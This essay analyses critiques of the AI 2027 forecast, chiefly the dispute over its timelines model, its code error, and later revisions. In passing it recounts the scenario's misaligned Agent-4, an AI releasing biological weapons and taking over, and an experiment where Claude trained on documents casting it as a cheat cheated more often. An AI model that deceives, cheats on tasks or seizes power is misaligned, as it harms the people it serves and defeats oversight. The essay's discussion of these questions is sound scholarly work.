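AI 2027 is franker about its uncertainty in its footnotes than in its main text. One footnote admits that the account of how an AI acquires drives includes speculation about networks that nobody can simply look inside, and calls the subject "terribly controversial and confusing". Another says that the authors were not at all confident that the government's contract with OpenBrain was the most likely arrangement, but wanted something concrete. In the foreword, Kokotajlo and his colleagues call their task impossible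 and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It is hard to argue that they hid their uncertainty, though they put much of it in footnotes that few people would read.

A story can still be a forecast if events can show it to be wrong. AI 2027 predicted in a footnote that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. At the time of writing, an existing agent scored 38 per cent and a typical skilled person about 70. Novelists don't usually make such testable predictions, or pay readers for corrections as the AI Futures Project offered to do. It promised rewards for errors and rival scenarios, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds about an important forecast enough that they would have written the scenario substantially differently.

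Marcus complained that the authors described no other scenarios. He was wrong, and he mentioned in a footnote that there are two endings and that he had concentrated on the darker one. The team's website also links to a third branch, by David Abecassis, and names three scenarios by other people that would have been good enough for the $2,500 prize. But Marcus had a point about the narrow range, since both endings reach superintelligence by the spring of 2028. The authors also gave no estimate of how likely the alternatives were.

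Alexander had said he wanted the scenario to be detailed enough that people would call it totally wrong and "write their own thing". Taylor Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quoted the remark and offered a sceptical forecast. Lunt published it after realising that gloating at Christmas 2027 would not count without a public prediction.

Lifland gave another reason for the story form in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said a scenario reaches a wide audience and feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Marcus objected to this effect, citing the experiment about Linda the bank teller as a reminder that people love vivid scenarios and are bad at judging their probability. He and Lifland agree that stories affect readers this way, but Lifland considers it useful because he thinks the danger is real and people underrate it.

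### How each agent leads to the next

Marcus thought this argument had a large gap, because the scenario describes a series of ever more impressive agents without explaining how to build them. Agent-2 never stops learning, which would require solving an old and difficult problem by January 2027. It improves by training on synthetic data, meaning material that AI systems generate themselves. Marcus agreed that this worked for mathematics and coding, because a computer can check the answers. But he saw no way to generate reliable data about what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones, or how a 30 per cent tariff would affect the world economy. He added that developers of self-driving cars had used synthetic data for close to a decade, and it had hardly solved their problem.

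Marcus was harsher about Agent-3, which arrives three months after Agent-2 thanks to "neuralese recurrence" and "iterated distillation and amplification". He compared these phrases to Star Trek's positronic brain, but both refer to real ideas. With neuralese, a model passes its internal numbers back to itself as it reasons, without first turning them into words. Researchers at Meta had already experimented with this. In iterated distillation and amplification, developers use extra computing power to get better answers from a model than it normally gives, for instance by letting it reason for longer. They then train the model to produce answers of that quality quickly, and repeat the process with the improved model.

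A loop of this kind produced superhuman players of the board game Go. But every game of Go has a clear winner, so the example doesn't refute Marcus's point about checking answers. His point is weak against the superhuman coder, since much of a coder's work can be tested. It is stronger against the later milestones, which require good judgement about which experiments to run and, in the race ending, about how to advise a government. AI 2027 blames the difficulty of checking answers for Agent-4's misalignment, but it assumes, as Marcus does not, that an AI trained in this way will still become extremely capable.

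Marcus's demand for a mechanism was partly unreasonable. For decades, people in the chip industry predicted how many transistors would fit on a chip without knowing the designs that would make it possible, relying on engineers' record of finding a way. But the record Marcus cited for AI was much worse. In 2012 people were promised driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 they were told that hallucinations would disappear within months. Google Duplex, a 2018 system for carrying out tasks by telephone, had still not fully materialised. Marcus called it inexcusable that AI 2027 did not reckon with this history.

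The trends behind AI 2027 and Marcus's examples are both real, but the trends are mostly about what AI can do in tests, while the examples are about how long developers take to make a product people can rely on. Marcus and Kokotajlo debated the same disagreement on *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*, a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode released in June 2025. Kokotajlo predicted AGI by 2028 from trends in computing power, and Marcus argued that developers had not solved basic problems he had identified in 2001.

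The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained asked more precisely about the gap between tests and real work. Kokotajlo and colleagues reproduced his exchange with Lifland, who told him that the forecast already included an estimate of the gap, and that it was fair to think AI would take longer to cross it. The host replied that the estimate ignored two of his four main concerns. For example, specialist companies own private data that an AI would need to become superhuman in their fields, and he expected them to ration it. He also thought an AI that succeeded four times out of five would be shockingly unreliable for tasks like autonomous cyberwarfare. These objections are more useful than the comparison with Star Trek because someone could try to measure the delay each would cause.

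Steve Newman, a software engineer thanked in the acknowledgements, made a similar objection in *AI 2027 Is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up part of a job helps only until the remaining part takes up most of the time. AI 2027 had estimated that progress to full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and about one year with it. If AI did 95 per cent of that work instantly but the rest went at human speed, the whole would still take five years. Newman thought there would be at least one such bottleneck.

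The authors endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argued that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best people at all of the work, so slow humans would not hold up any of it. Computing power for experiments could still be a bottleneck, but a better researcher would waste less of it. Greenblatt guessed that the best employee of an AI company gets about ten times as much from a given amount of computing power as a typical employee does. An AI that surpassed the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would get a hundred times as much as that employee.

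This answers Newman's point about tasks well, but it doesn't answer Marcus, because it assumes that a superhuman researcher will arrive, which he doubts. The factor of a hundred also extrapolates a pattern seen among people far beyond the range of human ability. *AI 2027 Thoughts*, a post on the LessWrong forum, cited Newman's argument and estimated that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about three years on average. That is much slower than in the scenario, but still fast enough to alarm most people.

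### Eight steps at 5 per cent

Marcus wrote that a serious analysis would have given a probability for each of the scenario's "longshots", and he illustrated this with a calculation. He supposed that the dark ending required eight independent conditions, each with a 1 in 20 chance, which makes the chance of all eight about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that this was indistinguishable from zero, and that an asteroid was vastly more likely to hit him. The newsletter that complained of mathiness repeated his result as a serious objection.

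The answer depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight, if independent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 26 billion |
| 20% | 1 in 390,000 |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |

Marcus called 5 per cent generous, perhaps ridiculously so, but he did not argue for the figure or list the eight conditions. He mentioned several candidates, including reliable agents, new forms of neuralese, particular political decisions, and humans going down without a fight. He also mixed up the story's two endings when he described the event whose probability he was calculating, which was humanity's replacement by domesticated, human-like animals in a "bloodless coup". The AI breeds the animals in the race ending, but the coup takes place in China in the slowdown ending.

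For simplicity, Marcus assumed that the steps were independent, meaning that one step makes the next neither more nor less likely, but that assumption makes a big difference. Elsewhere in the essay he argued that the steps were closely linked, because a late Agent-1 would delay everything after it. If so, an Agent-1 that arrives on time makes the later steps more likely to arrive on time too.

When steps are linked, the correct method is to multiply the chance of the first by the chance of the second *given that the first has happened*, and so on. Suppose a forecaster gives the first of the eight steps a 5 per cent chance, and each later step an 80 per cent chance if the step before it has happened and no chance otherwise. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1 per cent. That is about 270 million times Marcus's figure, even though this forecaster is at least as pessimistic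 as he is about every step, since none has more than a 5 per cent chance when viewed from the start.

Links between steps can also make the ending less likely. If Agent-3 caused a public scandal, officials might be much less willing to trust Agent-4, which would make a takeover harder. AI 2027 cannot simply assume that every link makes its ending more likely, but a useful estimate of the ending's probability still has to take the links into account.

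### One story and the many like it

Even a correct calculation would give only the probability of this exact story, and any detailed story about the future is very unlikely. The committee could vote seven to three, or the spies could steal Agent-2 in April, without changing who survives. If there were a thousand separate routes to an AI takeover, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of a takeover by one of them would be 10 per cent. The foreword describes the scenario as only one of many possible futures.

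In MIRI's response, Max Harms rejected much of the story but accepted its warning. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed eight of his disagreements with them. He expected several American companies to race without a single leader, and did not think China would clearly be behind. He doubted that the Trump administration would have sane and predictable AI policies. He also thought that companies would sell models as capable as Agent-3 instead of keeping them in-house. Yet MIRI published his view that routes through superintelligence currently look doomed.

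If the authors use this defence and claim only that *some* AI takeover is likely, they need evidence for that broader claim, and the details of one takeover supply very little. Alexander and Kokotajlo worked from the same story but disagreed widely about the chance of doom. The authors also gave no probability for the most important human decision in the plot, the committee's vote on Agent-4. Marcus was right to ask for numbers there, though his own number was useless.

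The authors had supplied some probabilities for the technical steps. Their supplement on timelines opens with a graph of when three forecasters, one of them a team, expected a superhuman coder. Marcus observed that all three allowed for a much later arrival, possibly after 2050, and that only one was 50 per cent confident of seeing it by 2027. Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, gave the medians as 2028, 2030 and 2033. By those figures none of the three was 50 per cent confident of 2027, so Marcus may have slightly overstated their confidence. *AI 2027 Thoughts* praised the authors for giving a suitably wide range of dates for superintelligence, from three months away to after 2100.

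Marcus called this supplement thoughtful and interesting, and thought it made a decent case that machines *might* code better than any human by 2027. He complained that it was hidden, which was an exaggeration, since the website links to the supplements from its menu and its foreword, though far more people must have read the story. He also argued that the supplement undermined the main text, because it covered only one of many things that had to happen. The supplement does make the story look like an early and extreme case, but it also counts against his description of the project as fiction, because the authors had published the uncertainty that he quoted against them. How well they had calculated those distributions became the main dispute of the summer.

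### Brian Chau in *City Journal*

On 10 April, a week after the forecast's release, Brian Chau had attacked it on different grounds in *City Journal*, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Chau thought the "AI safety community" was using the scenario to sell heavy-handed regulation that nobody needed, whereas Marcus wanted more regulation of AI and worried that the scenario would backfire.

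His main argument was that research fields reach diminishing returns. Discoveries come quickly at first and then become rare, so progress follows an S-curve, as it had for antibiotics, railways and computer processors. Chau quoted the economist Robin Hanson on why this might apply to AI. Hanson's idea is that the computing power tasks require follows a bell curve, on a scale where each mark stands for ten times as much power as the last. When computing power grows exponentially, AI moves along this scale at a steady speed. It masters a few tasks at first, then many as it passes the middle of the curve, then fewer again.

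This is a reasonable model, but it predicts a slowdown only for an AI that has passed the middle. An AI still approaching the middle would master new tasks faster and faster. Chau believed that AI had probably passed the middle, citing "preliminary evidence" that he did not describe, and stated flatly that progress was slowing. He did not mention METR's measurements of task length, which suggested the opposite. He also wrote that AI 2027 assumed uninterrupted compounding, but it included strong diminishing returns from adding AI coders.

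Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, gave better reasons to expect a slowdown. He argued that progress would slow as AI became more important, because nimble start-ups would turn into corporate service providers, customers would use up computing power that could have gone into research, and the public would turn against the technology. Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that these effects were real, but thought that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year and happen mostly out of public view, before the effects had time to build up. Leicht had expected this answer and replied that companies would need successful products to justify ever larger investments. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that private demonstrations would keep investors funding the work for a year. Their reply depends on the explosion being that fast, so the effects Leicht described would matter much more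 in a slower version of the scenario.

The forecasters found it easier to answer the writer Azeem Azhar, who calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15 to 17 per cent or more. They pointed out that the computing power used for the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17 per cent setback would delay growth by about six weeks.

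Chau spent much of the rest of his article on the cost of regulation. He cited an estimate by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute that complying with existing AI rules would cost between $4 billion and $177 billion, and that a single reporting rule might take a business up to 1,140 hours. The upper figure is 44 times the lower, so the estimate is very rough. More importantly, the cost of a rule is not evidence about how fast AI will improve. A high cost would be a good reason to reject a particular proposal, but AI 2027 contained no regulatory programme.

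Chau twice attacked the authors' sanity instead of their evidence. He wrote that the story read like "confessions from a psychiatric ward", then quoted a series of questions about whether AI might undermine nuclear deterrence or go rogue. He mocked the authors for "just asking questions", although in the scenario these are the worries of American defence officials. Later he quoted the passage in which an AI releases biological weapons and called it a forecast grounded more in "severe mental illness" than in reality. He gave no reason there to think such an attack impossible. The insults add nothing to his argument about diminishing returns, which deserved a longer treatment than he gave it.

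### Whether the warning speeds up the race

Chau considered the scenario marketing for regulation, but Marcus thought it worked as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that the companies' leaders want investors to believe AGI is imminent, and an independent group was now saying so in a gripping story. He thought this gave the companies money and political power, and that a plot full of conflict with China would encourage hawks in both countries to give them more. Marcus did not doubt the authors' intentions. He mostly praised their aim of getting people to act, agreed that the world was unprepared, and could not rule out AGI within ten years. But he thought they were speeding up the race they wanted to slow down.

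The online critic SE Gyges took this further in August 2025 and called the scenario a "funding pitch". Gyges noted that OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 but lost about $5 billion, expected to lose $8 billion in 2025, and was trying to raise $40 billion. Gyges reasoned that the company could survive only if its research soon led to something far more profitable than chatbot subscriptions, which is what happens to OpenBrain in the scenario. The scenario also gives OpenBrain a lead over its rivals that would appeal to investors and that outsiders could hardly check.

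Gyges thought it more likely that Kokotajlo could not see beyond OpenAI's worldview than that he was deliberately promoting the company. That possible bias is a reason to check the forecast carefully, but it is not evidence that the forecast is false. Gyges conceded that a claim can be very convenient for OpenAI and also be true. The forecast would also be a strange way to promote the company, since in one ending the AI kills the people who invested in it, and in the other a small committee controls it. Gyges later admitted misreading the progress multiplier as a comparison between OpenBrain and its competitors.

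The better part of Gyges's critique is about China. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings of AI 2027, and only the American one ever becomes safe. A reader could easily conclude that making AI safe and making sure America wins are the same task. The scenario was not meant to suggest this, but the conclusion follows naturally from its plot.

Marcus wrote that the authors never considered working with China. That is not quite right, because the slowdown ending includes a treaty, though the two countries sign it only after both have extremely powerful AI. Marcus wanted cooperation much earlier, through an international research programme on safer AI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which he had proposed in 2017. He also thought planning around export controls was short-sighted, because China would inevitably catch up. The authors disagreed. In their reply to Harms, they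 cited the administration's recent move to keep Nvidia's H20 chips from China as a sign that the administration could take advice from smart people.

Nobody has shown that AI 2027 caused an investor to put more money into AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues mentioned that Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had never made a product, was already worth $30 billion. Investors evidently did not need AI 2027 to believe in superintelligence. The heads of the leading companies were making similar predictions, so it is doubtful that withholding the forecast would have slowed anything down. Marcus's argument is more plausible for politicians, who were hearing about an intelligence explosion for the first time and already had reasons to worry about China, but it still rests on a guess about what they would otherwise have done.

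The authors' fullest reply about harmful side effects addressed a different fear, that stories about murderous AIs would teach real AIs to behave like them. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project argued that a model's character depends much more on the later stages of its training, when developers reward particular behaviour, than on the vast quantity of text it reads first. The team described an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents that portrayed it as a habitual cheat, and another on documents that portrayed it as honest. The first version cheated more often on a difficult task, but further training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The team added that one more story would be a tiny fraction of the text that AIs learn from. This last argument does not answer Marcus,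 because a vice president reads far fewer stories about AI than a language model does, and one of them could make a real difference.

Randaly had pointed out another possible drawback on 11 April, eight days after the release. The authors wanted to warn people, but by their own estimates AGI would probably arrive after 2027. That year would therefore probably pass without AGI, and the public would decide that the warning had been false shortly before it was needed. Lifland replied that 2027 was roughly each timeline forecaster's modal year for a superhuman coder. That made the title defensible as a statement of what they believed, but not a good choice for a warning, since people who had heard only the date would have no reason to keep listening in 2028.

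## Summer 2025: the dispute over the model behind the dates

Lifland based his statement that 2027 was the single most likely year for a superhuman coder on a computer simulation. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the supplement that Marcus had called thoughtful, describes the simulation. On 19 June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). He had meant to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but it kept spreading, so he read the code.

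### How the simulation produced a date

The supplement defines a superhuman coder strictly. The company must be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI coders as it has research engineers, and each AI coder must finish tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler of the supplement's two methods extends METR's trend. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded four times out of five on coding tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Jurkovic, who worked at METR, and Lifland assumed that this task length, or time horizon, was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run trend and the faster pace since 2024. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was about six weeks of work, and Lifland's was ten years.

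Lifland's figure is so long because he doubted that METR's tests resembled real work. He thought an AI that could do six-month projects inside a company could probably automate the company's coding. But real projects often lack the quick, clear feedback that the tests provide, and the people whose times METR recorded were new to the code. On problems from METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

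Lifland preferred the second method, which estimates the gaps between tests and real work one at a time. It starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the months AI would then need to handle large code bases, work without automatic feedback, run several connected projects, and close other such gaps. For working without feedback, Lifland's central estimate was six months and FutureSearch's was 18. These estimates were mostly judgements, since nobody had measured how long AI takes to cross such gaps. Randaly objected that this kind of forecasting has a poor record, because people discover more gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The supplement allowed for unknown gaps, but Lifland added only five and a half months for them.

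Both methods express the remaining progress as the number of months it would take at the 2024 pace. The simulation then shortens that time because AI increasingly helps with the research. In Lifland's version, AI makes algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives.

The simulation repeats this calculation thousands of times, drawing most of the numbers at random from the forecasters' ranges. In April 2025 Lifland's median was August 2027 by the simple method and December 2028 by the one he preferred. His overall forecast was 2030 because he expected factors outside the model to cause delays.

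Kokotajlo said the authors had formed their views and mostly finished writing the story before METR published its trend. The simulation is better understood as a check on a date they already found plausible, though Lifland said it was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved his own median to 2028.

### A curve that reaches infinity

If the doubling time stays the same, the time horizon grows exponentially. Lifland gave this a 45 per cent chance. He gave another 45 per cent to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and the remaining 10 per cent to growth that slows down. Most of titotal's critique concerns the curve for faster growth.

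On that curve the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after April 2025, around the end of 2028, even if AI gives no help with research. When titotal entered a date in 2030 into the formula, he got a negative complex number.

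The choice of curve makes a large difference to the forecast. These are the waits before any speed-up from AI assistance, using the forecasters' central estimates:

| Assumption about doubling | To a six-week horizon (about 10 doublings) | To a ten-year horizon (about 16 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Every 7 months, METR's long-run trend | 70 months | 114 months |
| Every 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
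| First in 4.5 months, each later one 10% quicker | 29 months | 37 months |

Lifland's much harder requirement for a superhuman coder adds 28 months to the wait if doubling continues steadily every 4.5 months, but only eight months on the accelerating curve. The disagreement over that requirement therefore matters much less on the accelerating curve.

Although titotal accepted that a formula that breaks down after a certain date can still be a fair approximation before it, he objected that the supplement gave almost no reason to prefer this curve to the many others that also speed up. One of its arguments supported the opposite conclusion. Lifland and Jurkovic had written that acceleration was more likely because companies used to hold finished models back for months but now released them sooner. But if the older models were finished earlier than their release dates suggest, progress since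 then has been slower than it looks. Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a full defence, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It admits that their thinking about the curve had been underdeveloped, but argues that they should have given acceleration more than a 45 per cent chance. Because the time horizon is relative to people, an AI that outperforms them on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. METR's researchers had written the same about AGI. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives, growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

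The other argument is that an AI that can plan, learn new skills and recover from failures should need to learn little more to go from one-year projects to two-year projects. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an AI Futures Project post from soon after the release, gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time. He needed those general skills, but not a separate ability to do twenty-year tasks. titotal doubted that this applied to language models, because they learn from examples, and there are far more tutorials for an hour's work than for a year's.

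The argument from infinity is sound, but it leaves open when the acceleration begins, and a forecast for 2027 depends on that. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, far above the 15 minutes at which the simulation started. He also estimated how much easier successive doublings become, without checking what his answers implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling would be about 7 per cent easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30 per cent easier between weeks and years. By his judgement, then, the published curve accelerated too much at short horizons compared with long ones. The authors kept the same type of curve because they found no better one that was equally simple.

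### The starting point, the uncertainty and the past

The 45 months depend only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent, not on the length of task that AI can do today. A Reddit user showed how odd this was by rerunning the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. This adds about 36 doublings, but the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median, however, moved to 2035, so the simulation as a whole was more sensitive to its starting point than the accelerating curve was.

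The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. This is a good answer, because if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the next doubling would take about 16 years for an AI 36 doublings behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Reddit user had combined a nanosecond horizon with a doubling time from a much later point on the curve.

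The same formula shows why titotal was right to worry about the 10 per cent. If each doubling were 5 per cent quicker than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, in 2032. At 15 per cent, it would take 30 months, until October 2027. The original simulation used 10 per cent in every accelerating run and fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although METR's measurements had a margin of error. When Lifland later let the rate of acceleration vary, his median moved by only one month, so fixing the rate had mostly made the forecast look more certain than it was.

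titotal's most damaging finding came from running the simulation backwards. It implied that AI research was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's estimate in the supplement was between 3 and 30 per cent.

The cause was a mistake in the code. When the multiplier started at 1.1, Lifland intended only the added 0.1 to grow exponentially, but the code made the whole multiplier grow that way. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI should have made algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Correcting the mistake moved the median by nine months. It also made the accelerating curve match METR's past measurements much better, though the authors attributed the fit largely to luck.

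titotal also found that the best-known graph of the forecast did not come from the simulation. It showed each doubling getting 15 per cent easier instead of 10, and the first version put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Alexander had called a version of it AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo had posted that new results seemed consistent with it. The authors apologised and later found another error in how they had drawn the curve. They pointed out that the graph showed faster growth in 2025 than the simulation typically did, so a comparison with the simulation would have made the new results look *better* for them. That is true, but they also conceded that the results were mainly evidence about the current doubling time and said little about acceleration.

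One of titotal's accusations was too strong. The supplement fits a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation doesn't use the result. It uses dates that the forecasters chose. He called the presentation a falsehood because he thought the supplement had left those dates out. They were in a table, and he withdrew the word, though he still found the write-up misleading. The forecasters agreed that it had been unclear and that the RE-Bench step had little point.

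Near the end of his critique, titotal drew six curves that could each be defended as a fit to METR's eleven data points, though he endorsed none of them. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from within a year to never. The authors liked this part enough to say it would have suited their own blog, and they answered that publishing several concrete forecasts was better than publishing none. But if all six curves fit the data, the data provide little support for any one date, and choosing between the curves depends on arguments like the one about infinite horizons.

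### How far the forecast moved

Lifland had already revised the simulation on 7 May but did not announce the change at the time. He credited all the revisions to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The most important revision accounted better for diminishing returns in software research, and it alone delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by 13 months in the simple method. Together the changes moved that method's median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the preferred method's from December 2028 to March 2030.

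Lifland and Kokotajlo first answered titotal in a comment. They thanked him and promised to correct the graph and the unclear passages. They wrote that his criticisms would not significantly change their overall median, but Lifland later added that they might. The two paid titotal $500 under their offer to reward people who found errors, and Johnson also received $500.

The May revisions and the corrected code moved Lifland's median by the simple method to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to about 30. The simulation's April 2025 estimate of the time until a superhuman coder was 28 months, and the corrections nearly doubled it to 55. The AI Futures Project called changes of this size normal in a young field. That may be true, but the changes also mean that a reader in April 2025 had little reason to trust the difference between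 2027 and 2029. The authors added a warning to the supplement that it relied substantially on intuition, and they replaced the whole model in December.

The corrections damaged the simulation more than the scenario. A 30 per cent chance is still high for an event of this importance, and Lifland's overall forecast had been 2030 from the beginning. But the corrections weakened the case for putting 2027 in the title. Even before Lifland corrected the code, the May revision had made 2027 and 2028 about equally likely in his preferred method.

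### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal had no objection to rough models or to science fiction. He objected to people attaching a "shoddy" model to a story, promoting it on podcasts as rigorous research, and leading others to base life decisions on it, which he said he had seen happen. In physics, he wrote, a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone relies on it, and he thought this one had neither. He declined to offer a forecast of his own, expecting that it would also be shaky and would make people overconfident. His advice was to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid anything that would "blow up in your face" if the forecast were wrong.

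Lifland replied that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school must give up a lot now for a career that lasts decades. If they ignore AGI because it is speculative, they are in effect assuming that it is far away. If they avoid all such commitments because the future is uncertain, they are acting as though it might be close. Lifland thought it better to write the assumption down as a number, so that others can criticise it and new evidence can change it. The authors summarised their view as "vibes+modeling" being better than vibes alone.

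He also thought titotal's advice was hard to apply without probabilities. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next thousand years and someone who takes seriously AI company employees' forecasts that it will arrive soon are both extremely uncertain, but they would make very different plans. A reader who works on AI policy added that some decisions have no safe middle course. Someone who expects AGI within a few years should try to influence the current government, while someone who expects it in thirty years might do better to spend a decade gaining expertise.

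These replies show that titotal's advice is incomplete, but they don't show that this model improves anyone's decisions. A bad model can be worse than none if people trust it because it looks precise. Another critic cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity in Europe before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. The law student in Lifland's example needs to know only whether AGI within a few years is a serious possibility, and could learn that from surveys of experts and METR's plain trend, without a simulation. The simulation was more useful to the forecasters, because writing their assumptions as code let strangers find the mistakes.

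### Who reported the dispute

The dispute seems to have stayed mostly on forums, blogs and newsletters. There is no known newspaper column or interview about it, though a fuller search might find one. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the critique on his blog under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" and called it excellent. He had argued for years that people who warn of AI catastrophe should submit their work to peer review and build formal models, and he thought the episode proved him right.

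Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long newsletter about AI, disagreed. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (24 June 2025), he called Cowen's demand absurd because titotal's critique was itself a review by a capable peer. He accepted several technical points, including the need for more uncertainty, and guessed that progress would be slower than the forecasters thought. But he felt that titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of physics, and that the criticisms affected the dates without overturning the basic picture.

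Cowen's complaint about formal modelling doesn't fit the case well, since AI 2027 had a formal model and the trouble was in its details. His argument about review was better, because the mistake in the code was still there on publication despite all the comments on drafts of the scenario. Mowshowitz's informal system found it only after the forecast had reached a very large audience, and titotal looked at the code only because of that audience.

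## August 2025 to January 2026: reports that the forecast had slipped

The dispute over the model stayed on forums and newsletters, and in August 2025 the national press still treated the scenario as a sign of growing alarm. On 21 August *The Atlantic* published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), a reported feature on people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. Wong found them more panicked than before and harder to dismiss. The feature opens with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who puts no money into his retirement account. Wong presented AI 2027 as a detailed hypothetical scenario in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027 and then wipes out humanity. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk, told Wong that people were about two years away from something they could lose control over.

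This was a fair summary of the race ending, but Tegmark had no part in writing AI 2027, and its authors were moving their forecasts later. Kokotajlo said the same month that his median for AGI was now the end of 2029.

### "Around 2030"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo agreed publicly that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication, he wrote, and were now a bit longer still. His usual answer had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". That date is his median for AGI, so the right comparison is with his earlier medians for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, lists them alongside Lifland's:

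| Median for AGI | April 2025 | Summer 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | End of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 |

AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

Kokotajlo's forecast did slip. If "2028" means the middle of that year, he thought AGI was a little over three years away when AI 2027 came out, and nearly five years away in January 2026. But most of this change had happened by August 2025, three months before the critics reacted to it. He had announced his earlier move from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, before the scenario came out, and repeated it to Douthat in May. His November 2025 estimate was also roughly the same as his view in November 2020, when he gave even odds that a "point of no return" would come by 2030.

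On 22 November the authors added their note to the foreword, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Those two words link to a web page about right-skewed histograms, which have a long tail on the right, here representing later dates. Giving the actual medians would have helped more readers than the link.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus told his newsletter readers that they could rest more easily. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, had noticed the change and was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods".

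Krishnan had some reason to be annoyed, because the authors had put 2027 in the title and explained in a footnote that their medians were later. Lifland was still vague in August 2026, when he told AXRP that the scenario showed what the team thought most likely, though "we could debate" whether this meant the median or the mode for timelines. Still, the charge of deception is too strong, because anyone who read the first footnote or listened to Douthat's interview could have learned that the authors expected AGI later than 2027. One early commenter had warned that the title would discredit the authors once 2027 passed without AGI, and it discredited them with Krishnan in less than eight months.

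Marcus's headline reported a real change, but "officially postponed" misleadingly suggests that the authors had scheduled AGI for 2027 and then rescheduled it. He also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably would not arrive this decade. But Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, so he thought the chances were close to even. Marcus was far more certain, writing that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term, "and never was". The November statement doesn't support that claim. A year later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, were again forecasting the superhuman AI researcher for 2027.

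### Did Washington build its policy on the scenario?

Marcus went further in the same post, writing that the United States had built its entire national policy on AI, "such as it is", around an idea that was not based on sound analysis. As far as he could tell, the White House took its cues from popular podcasts, which had promoted AI 2027.

The Trump administration preferred light regulation before AI 2027 came out, so that preference did not come from the scenario. It was also the opposite of what the authors wanted. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". According to Platformer's column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Trump officials at that time commonly believed that people were dramatically overstating the dangers of AI.

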